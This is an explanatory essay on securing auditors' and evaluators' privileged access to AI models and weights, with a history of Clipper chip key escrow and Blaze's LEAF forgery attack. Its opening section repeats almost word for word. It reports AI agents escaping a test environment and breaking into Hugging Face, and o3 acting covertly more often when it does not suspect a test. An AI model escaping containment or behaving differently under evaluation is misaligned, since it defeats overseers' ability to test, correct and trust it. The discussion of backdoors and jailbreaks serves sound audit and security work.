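# Security of audit, evaluation and logging access to AI models and their weights

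## What privileged access to an AI model is and why auditors need it

The companies that build the most capable AI models usually keep them on servers they control. Customers send text to the model and get text back, and the company can filter both. Auditors, outside evaluators and the company's own monitoring staff need to see more than that, so they use special channels, such as an unfiltered connection, a terminal at the company's office or an archive of logged conversations. These channels are privileged interfaces, meaning that they give their users more access to a system than ordinary users have. Their security matters because an intruder who takes one over can see what the auditor sees, and sometimes gets the same powers.

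Telephone companies, encryption designers and cloud providers faced this problem long before AI companies did. AI is unusual because its main asset is a file of numbers that a thief can copy once and then run without the company's help.

### How a model picks one token

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Suppose a toy model can output only three tokens, "mat", "sofa" and "moon", and receives the text "The cat sat on the". Its earlier layers turn the text into intermediate numbers called activations, in this case just 1 and 2, which change with every input. The last layer multiplies the activations by weights, which are numbers fixed during training, and adds up the results to give each token a raw score, or logit. The weights for "mat" are 1 and 0.5, so its logit is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

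| Token | Weights | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 1 and 0.5 | 2.0 | 65% | −0.44 |
| sofa | 0.3 and 0.5 | 1.3 | 32% | −1.14 |
| moon | −1 and 0 | −1.0 | 3% | −3.44 |

The model calculates the probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total of all three. The log-probabilities are the natural logarithms of those probabilities. The model then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, and the ordinary user sees only that token.

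A gradient measures how much a result would change if one of the numbers behind it changed slightly. Raising the second weight for "mat" by 0.1 raises that token's log-probability by about 0.07, so the gradient for that weight is about 0.7. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. An auditor or an attacker can instead compute gradients for the input to find which change to the prompt pushes the model toward a chosen answer.

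Suppose "moon" stands for a dangerous answer. A tester who sees only the output needs about 300 queries to estimate its 3% probability to within about one percentage point, while a tester who sees the log-probability needs only one query.

### Who gets in, and what they see

An evaluation interface serves people who test a particular model, usually before its release. They include the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The interface often exposes a model that customers cannot use, along with its raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. For the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*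 (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought.

Audits require broader access to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to mean outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims using non-public information. This information can include records of how the company used its computing power, samples of training logs, incident histories and interviews with staff. The newest arrangement places auditors on site. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic has said that these "embedded evaluators" would have access comparable to an employee's. In September 2026 it named Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first, though Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*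 reports that Anthropic was still working out what such evaluators may access.

A logging interface gives access to records of prompts, responses, reasoning text and the actions of AI agents. Security staff and automated monitors read these records every day, and auditors may ask for them too. The interface doesn't need access to the weights, but the records can include anything customers typed. Logs also record who connected through the other channels and what they did there, so the logging interface is the main tool for supervising privileged access as well as a form of it.

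An auditor may get some of these channels without others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they had hardly any evaluation interface.

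### Access levels

Levels of access to a model are usually described in terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box access lets auditors send inputs and see outputs, grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds a useful intermediate case, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its weights.

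*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns this scale into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and matches them to the standards in the EU's code of practice. A "helpful-only" model is a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, and a loss function is the formula that such training is designed to minimise. The filters are separate classifiers that block dangerous prompts and answers.

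| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; versions from various points in training; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; filters on or off | Standing instructions to the model, the tools it can use, a list of safeguards, performance of the filters | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control of how the model draws tokens, log-probabilities, responses of the filters | AL1 plus deployment settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
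| AL3 | AL2 plus full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, direct access to the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, the filters' thresholds | More than 20 business days |

In practice, outside evaluators have had much less access than the table describes. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. They consider AL2 achievable.

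The access levels rank how much of the model an evaluator can see, not how much damage a stolen login could do. AL1 already includes helpful-only versions with the filters off, so someone who steals an AL1 login learns little about how the model is built but still gets a tool that will attempt nearly anything.

The labels also mean different things in different papers. Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning under grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box or de facto white-box access. Brundage and colleagues use a separate scale, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit deserves, and they include logits in the "black-box" package of its lowest level. A contract that promises "grey-box access" therefore does little to define what the security team has to protect.

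### Why outputs can be too little

Casper and colleagues gave the first full statement of the case for giving auditors more than query access. Their argument starts from the fact that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter and will miss any failures their guesses don't cover. Queries can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can rule one out. For example, if a backdoor makes a model misbehave when it sees a secret phrase, testers who don't know the phrase will probably miss it.

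With access to gradients, auditors can search for effective attacks and rely less on guessing. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023, by running a gradient search on an open model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model can also learn what it could still do if someone removed its safety training, because fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of that training.

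Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views, to show how access to activations helps auditors. An auditor who sees only outputs can only collect conversations and look for pandering. Access to activations lets the auditor train a classifier to tell from the model's internals whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, this suggests that the model has no information about the user's politics to pander to, though a classifier may also fail because it is a poor one. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

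By 2026 auditors had a more pressing reason to need privileged access, because models had become good at telling tests from real use and some behaved differently when they detected a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning text of the model o3. Removing passages in which the model speculated about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages in another set of runs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary black-box access does not allow this kind of editing. Reasoning text also doesn't always show when a model suspects a test. When Anthropic examined the internals of its model Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unstated test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

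Apollo Research evaluates models commercially, so it has an interest in the better access it requests here, and the 6.5% figure depends on the accuracy of the tools that produced it. Still, the o3 result is hard to dismiss, because it shows the model's behaviour changing when only its belief about being tested changes.

The best argument for black-box access comes from *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), which calls it the necessary minimum and describes three advantages: it works on any kind of model, it carries less risk than stronger access, and its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. The third advantage no longer holds if the system behaves differently under test. The other two still hold, and the paper's question of which audits need more access remains open.

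### What deeper access buys, in numbers

Goyal, Cen and Ho studied that question in November 2026 by simulating audits. They varied three of the auditor's resources: access (how many of the model's layers the auditor can see), data (the number of queries or recorded exchanges), and compute (the size of the "probe", a small neural network that carries out the audit). They trained probes 64 times at every combination on a grid and compared the scores on three tasks.

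One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers to test this. Deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was moderately large. This is expected because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs, so an auditor mostly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

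The probes needed more than the model's predictions to detect a dishonest developer, who sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored detection by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random manipulated response above a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With access to predictions alone, the probes stayed at about 0.50 however much data and compute they had. Access to the logit added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05.

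Lie detection fell in between. The researchers tried to detect whether a given reply from four openly available language models, with 24 to 72 billion weights, was a lie. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the detection score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data could nearly make up for a lack of access. Detection scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer. Combining the larger set of transcripts with hidden-layer access raised the score to 0.98. For Mistral's model, one of the four, more data closed the gap entirely.

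So an auditor who cannot get deeper access can sometimes make up for it with data and compute, but not for detecting manipulation. The lie-detection result may be the most useful for security, because it suggests that a developer could expose one layer's activations and withhold the rest without weakening the audit much, though I would not rely heavily on that result.

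## What privileged access to an AI model is and why auditors need it

Companies that build the most capable AI models usually keep them on servers they control. A customer sends text to the model and gets text back, and the company can filter the traffic in both directions. Auditors, outside evaluators and the company's own monitoring staff need to see more than that, so they work through special channels, such as an unfiltered connection, a terminal at the company's office, or an archive of logged conversations. Each is a privileged interface, a channel that gives its users more access to a system than ordinary users have. Its security matters because an intruder who takes it over can see what the auditor sees and sometimes do what the auditor can do.

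Telephone companies, encryption designers and cloud providers ran into this problem long before AI companies did. AI's main asset is unusual because it is a file of numbers that a thief can copy once and then run without the company.

### How a model picks one token

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, a toy model given the text "The cat sat on the" might have three possible next tokens, "mat", "sofa" and "moon". Its earlier layers turn the text into intermediate numbers called activations, which change with the input. In this example there are two activations, 1 and 2. The last layer multiplies them by weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and adds the results to give each token a raw score, or logit. For "mat", the weights are 1 and 0.5, so the logit is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

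| Token | Weights | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 1 and 0.5 | 2.0 | 65% | −0.44 |
| sofa | 0.3 and 0.5 | 1.3 | 32% | −1.14 |
| moon | −1 and 0 | −1.0 | 3% | −3.44 |

To get the probabilities, the model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all three. The log-probabilities are the natural logarithms of those probabilities. The model then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, and an ordinary user sees only the chosen word.

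A gradient measures how much a result changes relative to a small change in one of the numbers used to compute it. Raising the second weight for "mat" by 0.1 increases that token's log-probability by about 0.07, so the gradient is about 0.7. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. An auditor or attacker can instead compute gradients for the input to learn which change to the prompt pushes the model toward a chosen answer.

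Suppose "moon" stands for a dangerous answer. A tester who sees only the model's output needs about 300 queries to estimate the answer's 3% probability to within about one percentage point, while a tester who sees the log-probability can calculate it from a single query.

### Who gets in, and what they see

An evaluation interface serves people who test a particular model, usually before its release. They include the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The interface often gives testers access to a model that customers can't use and to its raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI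 all gave this kind of access to their most capable internal models for the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Audits involve more access to a company's internal information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims using non-public information. This can include records of how the company used its computing power, samples of training logs, incident histories and interviews with staff. In the newest arrangement, "embedded evaluators" work inside the company. Anthropic has said they would have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty,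 part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but was still working out what such evaluators may access.

A logging interface holds records of prompts, responses, reasoning text and the actions of AI agents. Security staff and automated monitors read these records, and auditors may ask for them too. The interface doesn't need access to the weights, but its records can contain anything customers typed. It is itself a privileged interface, and it is also the main tool for supervising privileged access, because logs record who connected through the other channels and what they did there.

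In practice, auditors may get some of these channels but hardly any evaluation interface. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts that three outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven pre-agreed questions, but could not query the main model involved.

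### Access levels

The usual scale for model access comes from software testing. Black-box access lets auditors send inputs and see outputs, grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) adds a useful intermediate case, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its weights.

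In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) turned this scale into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and matched them to the standards in the EU's code of practice. A "helpful-only" model is a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, and a loss function is the formula whose value such training is meant to minimise. The filters are separate classifiers that block dangerous prompts and answers.

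| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; versions from various points in training; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; filters on or off | Standing instructions to the model, the tools it can use, a list of safeguards, performance of the filters | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control of how the model draws tokens, log-probabilities, responses of the filters | AL1 plus deployment settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
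| AL3 | AL2 plus full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, direct access to the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, the filters' thresholds | More than 20 business days |

In practice, outside evaluators have had much less access than the table describes. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. They consider AL2 within reach.

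The levels rank how much of the model an evaluator can see, not how much damage a stolen login could do. Even AL1 includes helpful-only versions with the filters off, so someone who steals an AL1 credential learns little about how the model is built but still gets a tool that will attempt nearly anything.

The labels also vary in meaning between papers. Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box or de facto white-box access. Brundage and colleagues use a separate scale, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit deserves, and they include logits in the "black-box" package of its lowest level. A contract that promises "grey-box access" therefore does little to specify what the security team has to protect.

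### Why outputs can be too little

Casper and colleagues gave the first full statement of the case for giving auditors more than query access. Their argument starts from the fact that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss any failure that their guesses don't trigger. Queries can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can rule it out. For example, a test will probably miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase, if the test's author doesn't know the phrase.

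With access to gradients, auditors can search for attack prompts and rely less on guessing. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023, by running a gradient search on an open model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. Fine-tuning a model lets evaluators learn what it could still do if someone removed its safety training, most of which can be undone with a small number of harmful examples.

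Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views, to illustrate the value of access to activations. An auditor who sees only outputs can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but one who also sees activations can train a classifier to tell from them whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model may not have picked up the user's politics and so can't pander to them. The classifiers may also just be poor, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

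By 2026 auditors had a more pressing reason to need privileged access, because models had become good at telling tests from real use and some behaved differently when they recognized a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which the model speculated about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary black-box access does not allow such edits. Reading the reasoning text also doesn't reveal all test awareness. When Anthropic examined the internals of its model Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unstated test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words.

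Apollo Research evaluates models professionally, so it has an interest in the better access it asks for here, and the 6.5% figure depends on the accuracy of the tools that produced it. The o3 result is still hard to dismiss, because the researchers altered only the text about testing and the model's behaviour changed.

It also weakens the best argument for black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls such access the necessary minimum and describes three advantages: it works on any kind of model, it carries less risk than stronger access, and its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. The third no longer holds if the system behaves differently under test. The other two still hold, and the paper's open question of which audits need more access remains unanswered.

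### What deeper access buys, in numbers

Cen returned to that question with Goyal and Ho in November 2026. They simulated audits in which the auditor has three resources: access (how many of the model's layers the auditor can see), data (the number of queries or recorded exchanges) and compute (the size of the "probe", a small neural network that carries out the audit). They trained probes at every combination on a grid, 64 runs each, and compared the scores on three tasks.

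One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers for this task. Deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. This is expected, because the gap is calculated from outputs and an auditor mostly needs enough of them.

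Results differed for detecting a dishonest developer, who sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The score is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random manipulated response above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With access to predictions alone, the probes stayed at about 0.50 however much data and compute they had. Access to the logit added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05.

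Lie detection fell in between. The researchers used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion weights and asked whether a given reply was a lie. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data nearly made up for the lack of access. Detection scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, against 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer. Combining the larger dataset with hidden-layer access raised the score to 0.98.

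So an auditor who cannot get deeper access can sometimes substitute data and compute, but not for detecting manipulation. The lie-detection result may be the most useful for security, because it suggests that a developer could expose one layer's activations and withhold the rest without weakening the audit much. But one benchmark is limited evidence for this, and one of the four models, Mistral's, kept yielding more from deeper layers. When Goyal and colleagues tried their best-equipped probes on kinds of lies absent from the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie more access made the probes worse. The fairness and manipulation results come from tiny classifiers on synthetic data.

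### Every channel needs its own defences

Every privileged interface needs its own authentication to check who is connecting, its own isolation from the company's other systems, and somebody to supervise its use. An attacker only has to get through the weakest interface. Suppose a company runs ten interfaces and each has, for illustration, a 1% chance per year of a break-in, independently of the others. The chance of at least one break-in that year is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Real interfaces are not independent, since one evaluator's laptop may connect to two of them, but adding an interface lowers the total risk only if it replaces a less secure one.

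Brundage and colleagues call a version of this boundary mismatch. A company may protect its public service with logins, rate limits and abuse monitoring, but leave its internal code or the storage for its weights comparatively exposed. A thief who gets in that way can run the model without any of the public safeguards. They worry that auditors will inspect the strong boundary and miss the weak one. The channel that auditors use to reach the model can also be a weak boundary.

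Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues both think the risk can be managed through interfaces that never release the weights, secure on-site rooms and confidentiality agreements. Casper's group goes further, saying such measures can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level of existing practices. That claim rests mostly on analogy with financial audits and nuclear inspections, and it could not be checked against a track record because there had been no white-box pilot on a closed model by the start of 2026.

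Reuters reports that the labs have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators work, to stop them from carrying secrets to rivals. But an employee who watches a test learns what it is, and the developer can then train for it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need privacy and security as much as model owners do, and that current methods neglect evaluators' needs.

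### Four harms

A compromised channel can lead to theft, tampering, disclosure or misuse of an unprotected model. (Hurel and colleagues divide the risks more finely, into seven categories.) These harms call for different defences, and a channel protected against one may still be vulnerable to another.

Theft means obtaining a copy of the weights, which the developer then can't recall. It can happen even when the weights aren't shared directly. Casper and colleagues write that sharing a small subset of weights is probably harmless, but that sharing the products of weights and activations may let an outsider reconstruct the model. In the toy example, anyone who sees the product, 1.0, and the activation, 2, can divide to get the weight, 0.5.

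Tampering means that an intruder changes something instead of taking it. Fine-tuning access is the obvious route if the altered model can be put back into use, but the intruder may equally target the filters, a test result or the logs that would have shown the intrusion.

Disclosure covers everything confidential except the weights: customers' conversations, training methods, the filters' known weaknesses, and the evaluator's unpublished tests. It can happen without an intruder. Charnock and colleagues mention evaluators who work for several companies and unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next.

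Someone can misuse an unprotected model without copying it or seeing its internals. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator, who might ask a helpful-only version with no filters for help with a cyberattack. If someone notices the misuse, the developer can stop it by revoking the evaluator's credential.

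## The Clipper chip and the case against key escrow

Governments wanted a built-in way to read encrypted messages decades before anyone audited an AI model, and cryptographers have argued with them since 1993 about whether this can be done safely. The usual proposal is key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a decryption key or the means to recover it. Key escrow is one form of exceptional access, the general term for building in a way for an authorised outsider, usually a government, to read protected data.

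### How key escrow works

Encryption systems typically protect a message with a session key, a random number that both scrambles and unscrambles the message and serves for one conversation or file. The sender's device then has to get the session key to the recipient. One way is to encrypt it with the recipient's public key, which anyone may know, so that only the recipient's matching private key can recover it. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, describe a frequently suggested way to add escrow to this:

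1. The sender's device encrypts the message with a session key.
2. It encrypts the session key with the recipient's public key and attaches the result.
3. It encrypts the session key a second time, with the public key of an escrow agent, and attaches that copy too.
4. Police with a warrant intercept the package and take the second copy to the agent, who decrypts it and hands over the session key.
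5. The police decrypt the message.

The recipient never needs the second copy, and neither party learns that the agent has opened it. The cipher is as strong as before, but anyone who steals the agent's private key can, like the police, read every message that carries a copy made for that agent.

### The chip and its access field

Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the company announced a device in 1992 that encrypted ordinary phone calls. The US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so it persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper, a new system designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), and agreed to buy a large number of the devices. The government announced the system in April 1993. Other manufacturers had an incentive to adopt Clipper because they could export products containing it freely, while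 US law otherwise classed strong encryption as a munition that needed an export licence. NIST, the government's standards agency, made the design a voluntary federal standard in its *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994).

Clipper used a secret key for escrow, whereas the scheme above uses a public one. Each chip had its own "unit key", and two agencies, NIST and a division of the Treasury, were each to hold one component of it. NIST (1993) promised that only officials with legal authority for a wiretap would get both. The components were combined using exclusive-or, which compares two binary numbers and writes 1 wherever the digits differ and 0 wherever they match. If one agency holds 0110 and the other 1101, the key is 1011. An agency that has only 0110 knows nothing about the key, because every possible key is still equally likely.

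At the start of each conversation the chip produced a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, of 128 bits (binary digits).

| Part of the LEAF | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unit identifier | 32 bits | The chip's serial number, which tells the escrow agents which unit key to release |
| Encrypted session key | 80 bits | The key to this conversation, encrypted with the chip's unit key |
| Checksum | 16 bits | A short number that lets the receiving chip test whether the LEAF is valid |

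The chip then encrypted all three parts together with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips. To listen in, police recorded the call and its LEAF, removed the outer layer with the family key and read the serial number. They sent that number and their authorisation to the two agents, and combined the two components they received into the unit key. With the unit key they decrypted the session key, which they then used to decrypt the call. Every call from a chip relied on the same unit key, so a warrant for one conversation also gave police the means to decrypt any others they had recorded from that chip.

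The checksum was meant to stop Clipper users from omitting the LEAF or replacing it with nonsense to evade wiretaps. The chips decrypted nothing until they received a LEAF that passed a check. But the receiving chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it couldn't verify that the encrypted session key in the LEAF was real. It could only calculate a checksum from information it had, such as the current session key, and compare the result with the 16-bit checksum in the LEAF.

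### Blaze's attack

The NSA gave Blaze a prototype card containing a related chip with the same escrow system, and agreed that he could publish what he found. Blaze first tried the obvious attacks, which he described in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). A LEAF with one bit changed failed the check, and so did one reused from an earlier session.

The weakness was the length of the checksum. Sixteen bits can take only 65,536 values, so when the chip decrypts a random 128-bit string with the family key, the checksum is right once in 65,536 tries on average. A user can find such a string without knowing the family key or the checksum formula, because the user's own chip will test any LEAF it receives. A cheating sender agrees on a session key with the recipient, feeds random strings to the local chip until one passes, and sends that one. The recipient's unmodified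 chip accepts it too and decrypts the message as usual. Police who decrypt the forged LEAF find a random serial number and a random string where the session key should be.

Each try took Blaze about 38 milliseconds, so the average search would take 65,536 × 0.038 seconds, or about 42 minutes. With 60 cards working in parallel, it would take under 45 seconds. That was still too slow for a phone call, and the caller couldn't start early because the two devices agree on a session key only when the call begins. The delay mattered much less for email, fax and stored files. Blaze built a file-encryption program that used forged LEAFs and found that, apart from the wait, it worked just like the approved version.

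Two users who were both willing to cheat didn't need to search for a valid LEAF. The sender could transmit no LEAF, and the recipient could load one generated by their own chip. Blaze thought this was less damaging to the government's plan because it didn't work with people who used Clipper as intended, but it was also harder to prevent.

Both tricks defeated the access function but left the cipher intact, so outsiders could not read Clipper messages any more easily than before. Blaze remarked that users were in some sense safer, because a forged LEAF removed one way of attacking them. Police were not a party to the conversation, so once the chips were in use, their access depended on a check that ran inside equipment belonging to the people they wanted to monitor.

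Blaze also considered several repairs. If the chip took two seconds to check a LEAF, forgery would take about 50 times as long, but honest users would notice the delay and forgers could buy more cards. If the chip shut down after too many invalid LEAFs, an attacker could disable it by injecting noise into the line. A 32-bit checksum would work better. At 38 milliseconds a try, forging a LEAF would take about five years on average with one card, or about a month with 60. The 128-bit field had no spare room for the longer checksum, but dropping 16 bits of the encrypted session key would make room. Police would then have to guess the missing bits, which Blaze expected to take a few seconds. Even with the longer checksum, two cheating users could still leave the LEAF out.

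In a response that circulated online as *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994), NIST maintained that escrow had met its basic design objective of secure communication with lawful wiretaps, and pointed out that the scheme was voluntary. This fairly describes how Clipper worked for people who followed the rules, but it is a weak defence of a system for catching people who don't. Making the scheme voluntary weakened it further, since a criminal could buy other encryption.

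Frankel and Yung's *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* reported attacks on Clipper and on several rival escrow designs, so Clipper's designers were not unusually careless. Blaze doubts that his own paper decided the chip's fate. In his 2011 account he gives more weight to the danger of a growing database of keys and to cost, because Clipper required special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free. Only AT&T ever made a full product with the chip. The government gave up on escrow around the end of the 1990s, and NIST formally withdrew the standard in 2015.

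The Clipper attack supports a narrower conclusion about privileged interfaces than its reputation suggests. It shows that expert designers can make a mistake in an access mechanism that one outsider with a sample can find. Blaze's method kept the police out but let nobody else in, so it does not show that intruders will steal escrowed keys.

### The case against exceptional access

The theft problem was central to a broader critique that eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, published in 1997 and updated a year later. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, & Trusted Third Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) argued that most of the danger came from what governments were asking for, whatever the design. A company that backs up its own keys can keep them in a safe deposit box and tell its staff who may fetch them. But governments wanted access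 to all encrypted data, including live communications, without the user's knowledge, and US rules of the time called for it within two hours at any time of day. When American and British leaders revived the demand in the 2010s, the same eleven and four new colleagues wrote *Keys Under Doormats*.

Some of their objections concern the loss of forward secrecy. Forward secrecy means that two devices agree on a new session key for every conversation and delete it afterwards. Suppose an intruder records a company's traffic for a year and then breaks into its server for three days. With forward secrecy, the intruder can read at most those three days of traffic, because the earlier keys no longer exist. Escrow requires someone to keep the means of recovering old keys, so a thief who gets the escrow key can read the whole year. Abelson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that all known methods of third-party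 escrow conflicted with forward secrecy. They added that modern systems often use one key both to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so whoever obtains the key to read messages can also forge them.

The complexity argument against key escrow is that releasing keys securely takes many steps. For every request, an escrow agent has to confirm the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates it covers, then recover the right key, send it securely and keep a record. Abelson and colleagues counted over 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone that might make such requests. If officers prove their identity with digital signatures, someone who steals one officer's signing key can forge requests for many other people's keys. Engineers also find it harder to test a feature that is meant to go unnoticed. Even ordinary encryption software is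 hard to get right. The Heartbleed bug of the 2010s came from one missing check in a widely used program, lasted two years and exposed 17% of websites to data theft.

An escrow agent also holds in one place the keys that an attacker would otherwise have to steal separately. In the simplest design, every device encrypts its session keys with the agent's single public key, so stealing the matching private key exposes every user. An agent could use a different key for each user, but would then have to distribute and protect millions of keys. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) cites the theft of personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management, which harmed many agencies that had relied on that one insecure institution.

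"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) describes jurisdiction as possibly the greatest obstacle to giving police access to encrypted data. If American police can open a phone sold worldwide, other governments will ask for the same access. German companies may not want a product whose data the FBI can read. For a message between the United States and China, someone must decide whether both governments hold a key and whether either can use it alone.

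These arguments aren't equally strong. Escrow for communications inherently conflicts with forward secrecy, but the conflict matters less for a locked phone or an archive, where a long-lived key has to exist anyway. The risks from complexity and concentrated targets are matters of degree, and neither report estimates how likely a theft would be. The reports' most direct evidence is that intruders have used telephone wiretapping systems, which are a different kind of interface from key escrow.

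The analysis also left out the benefits of police access. Blaze's retrospective offers some evidence that those benefits were smaller than police had predicted. Investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 US wiretap cases in 2010, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. However, those figures don't cover seized phones, which were at the centre of the dispute by 2016.

### Apple's Cloud Key Vault

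In August 2016 Apple's head of security engineering described a system that seemed to weaken the critics' case. Apple wanted to let customers who lost all their devices recover saved passwords from an online backup. In practice, the backup was encrypted with the customer's phone PIN. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so anyone who got the file could try them all.

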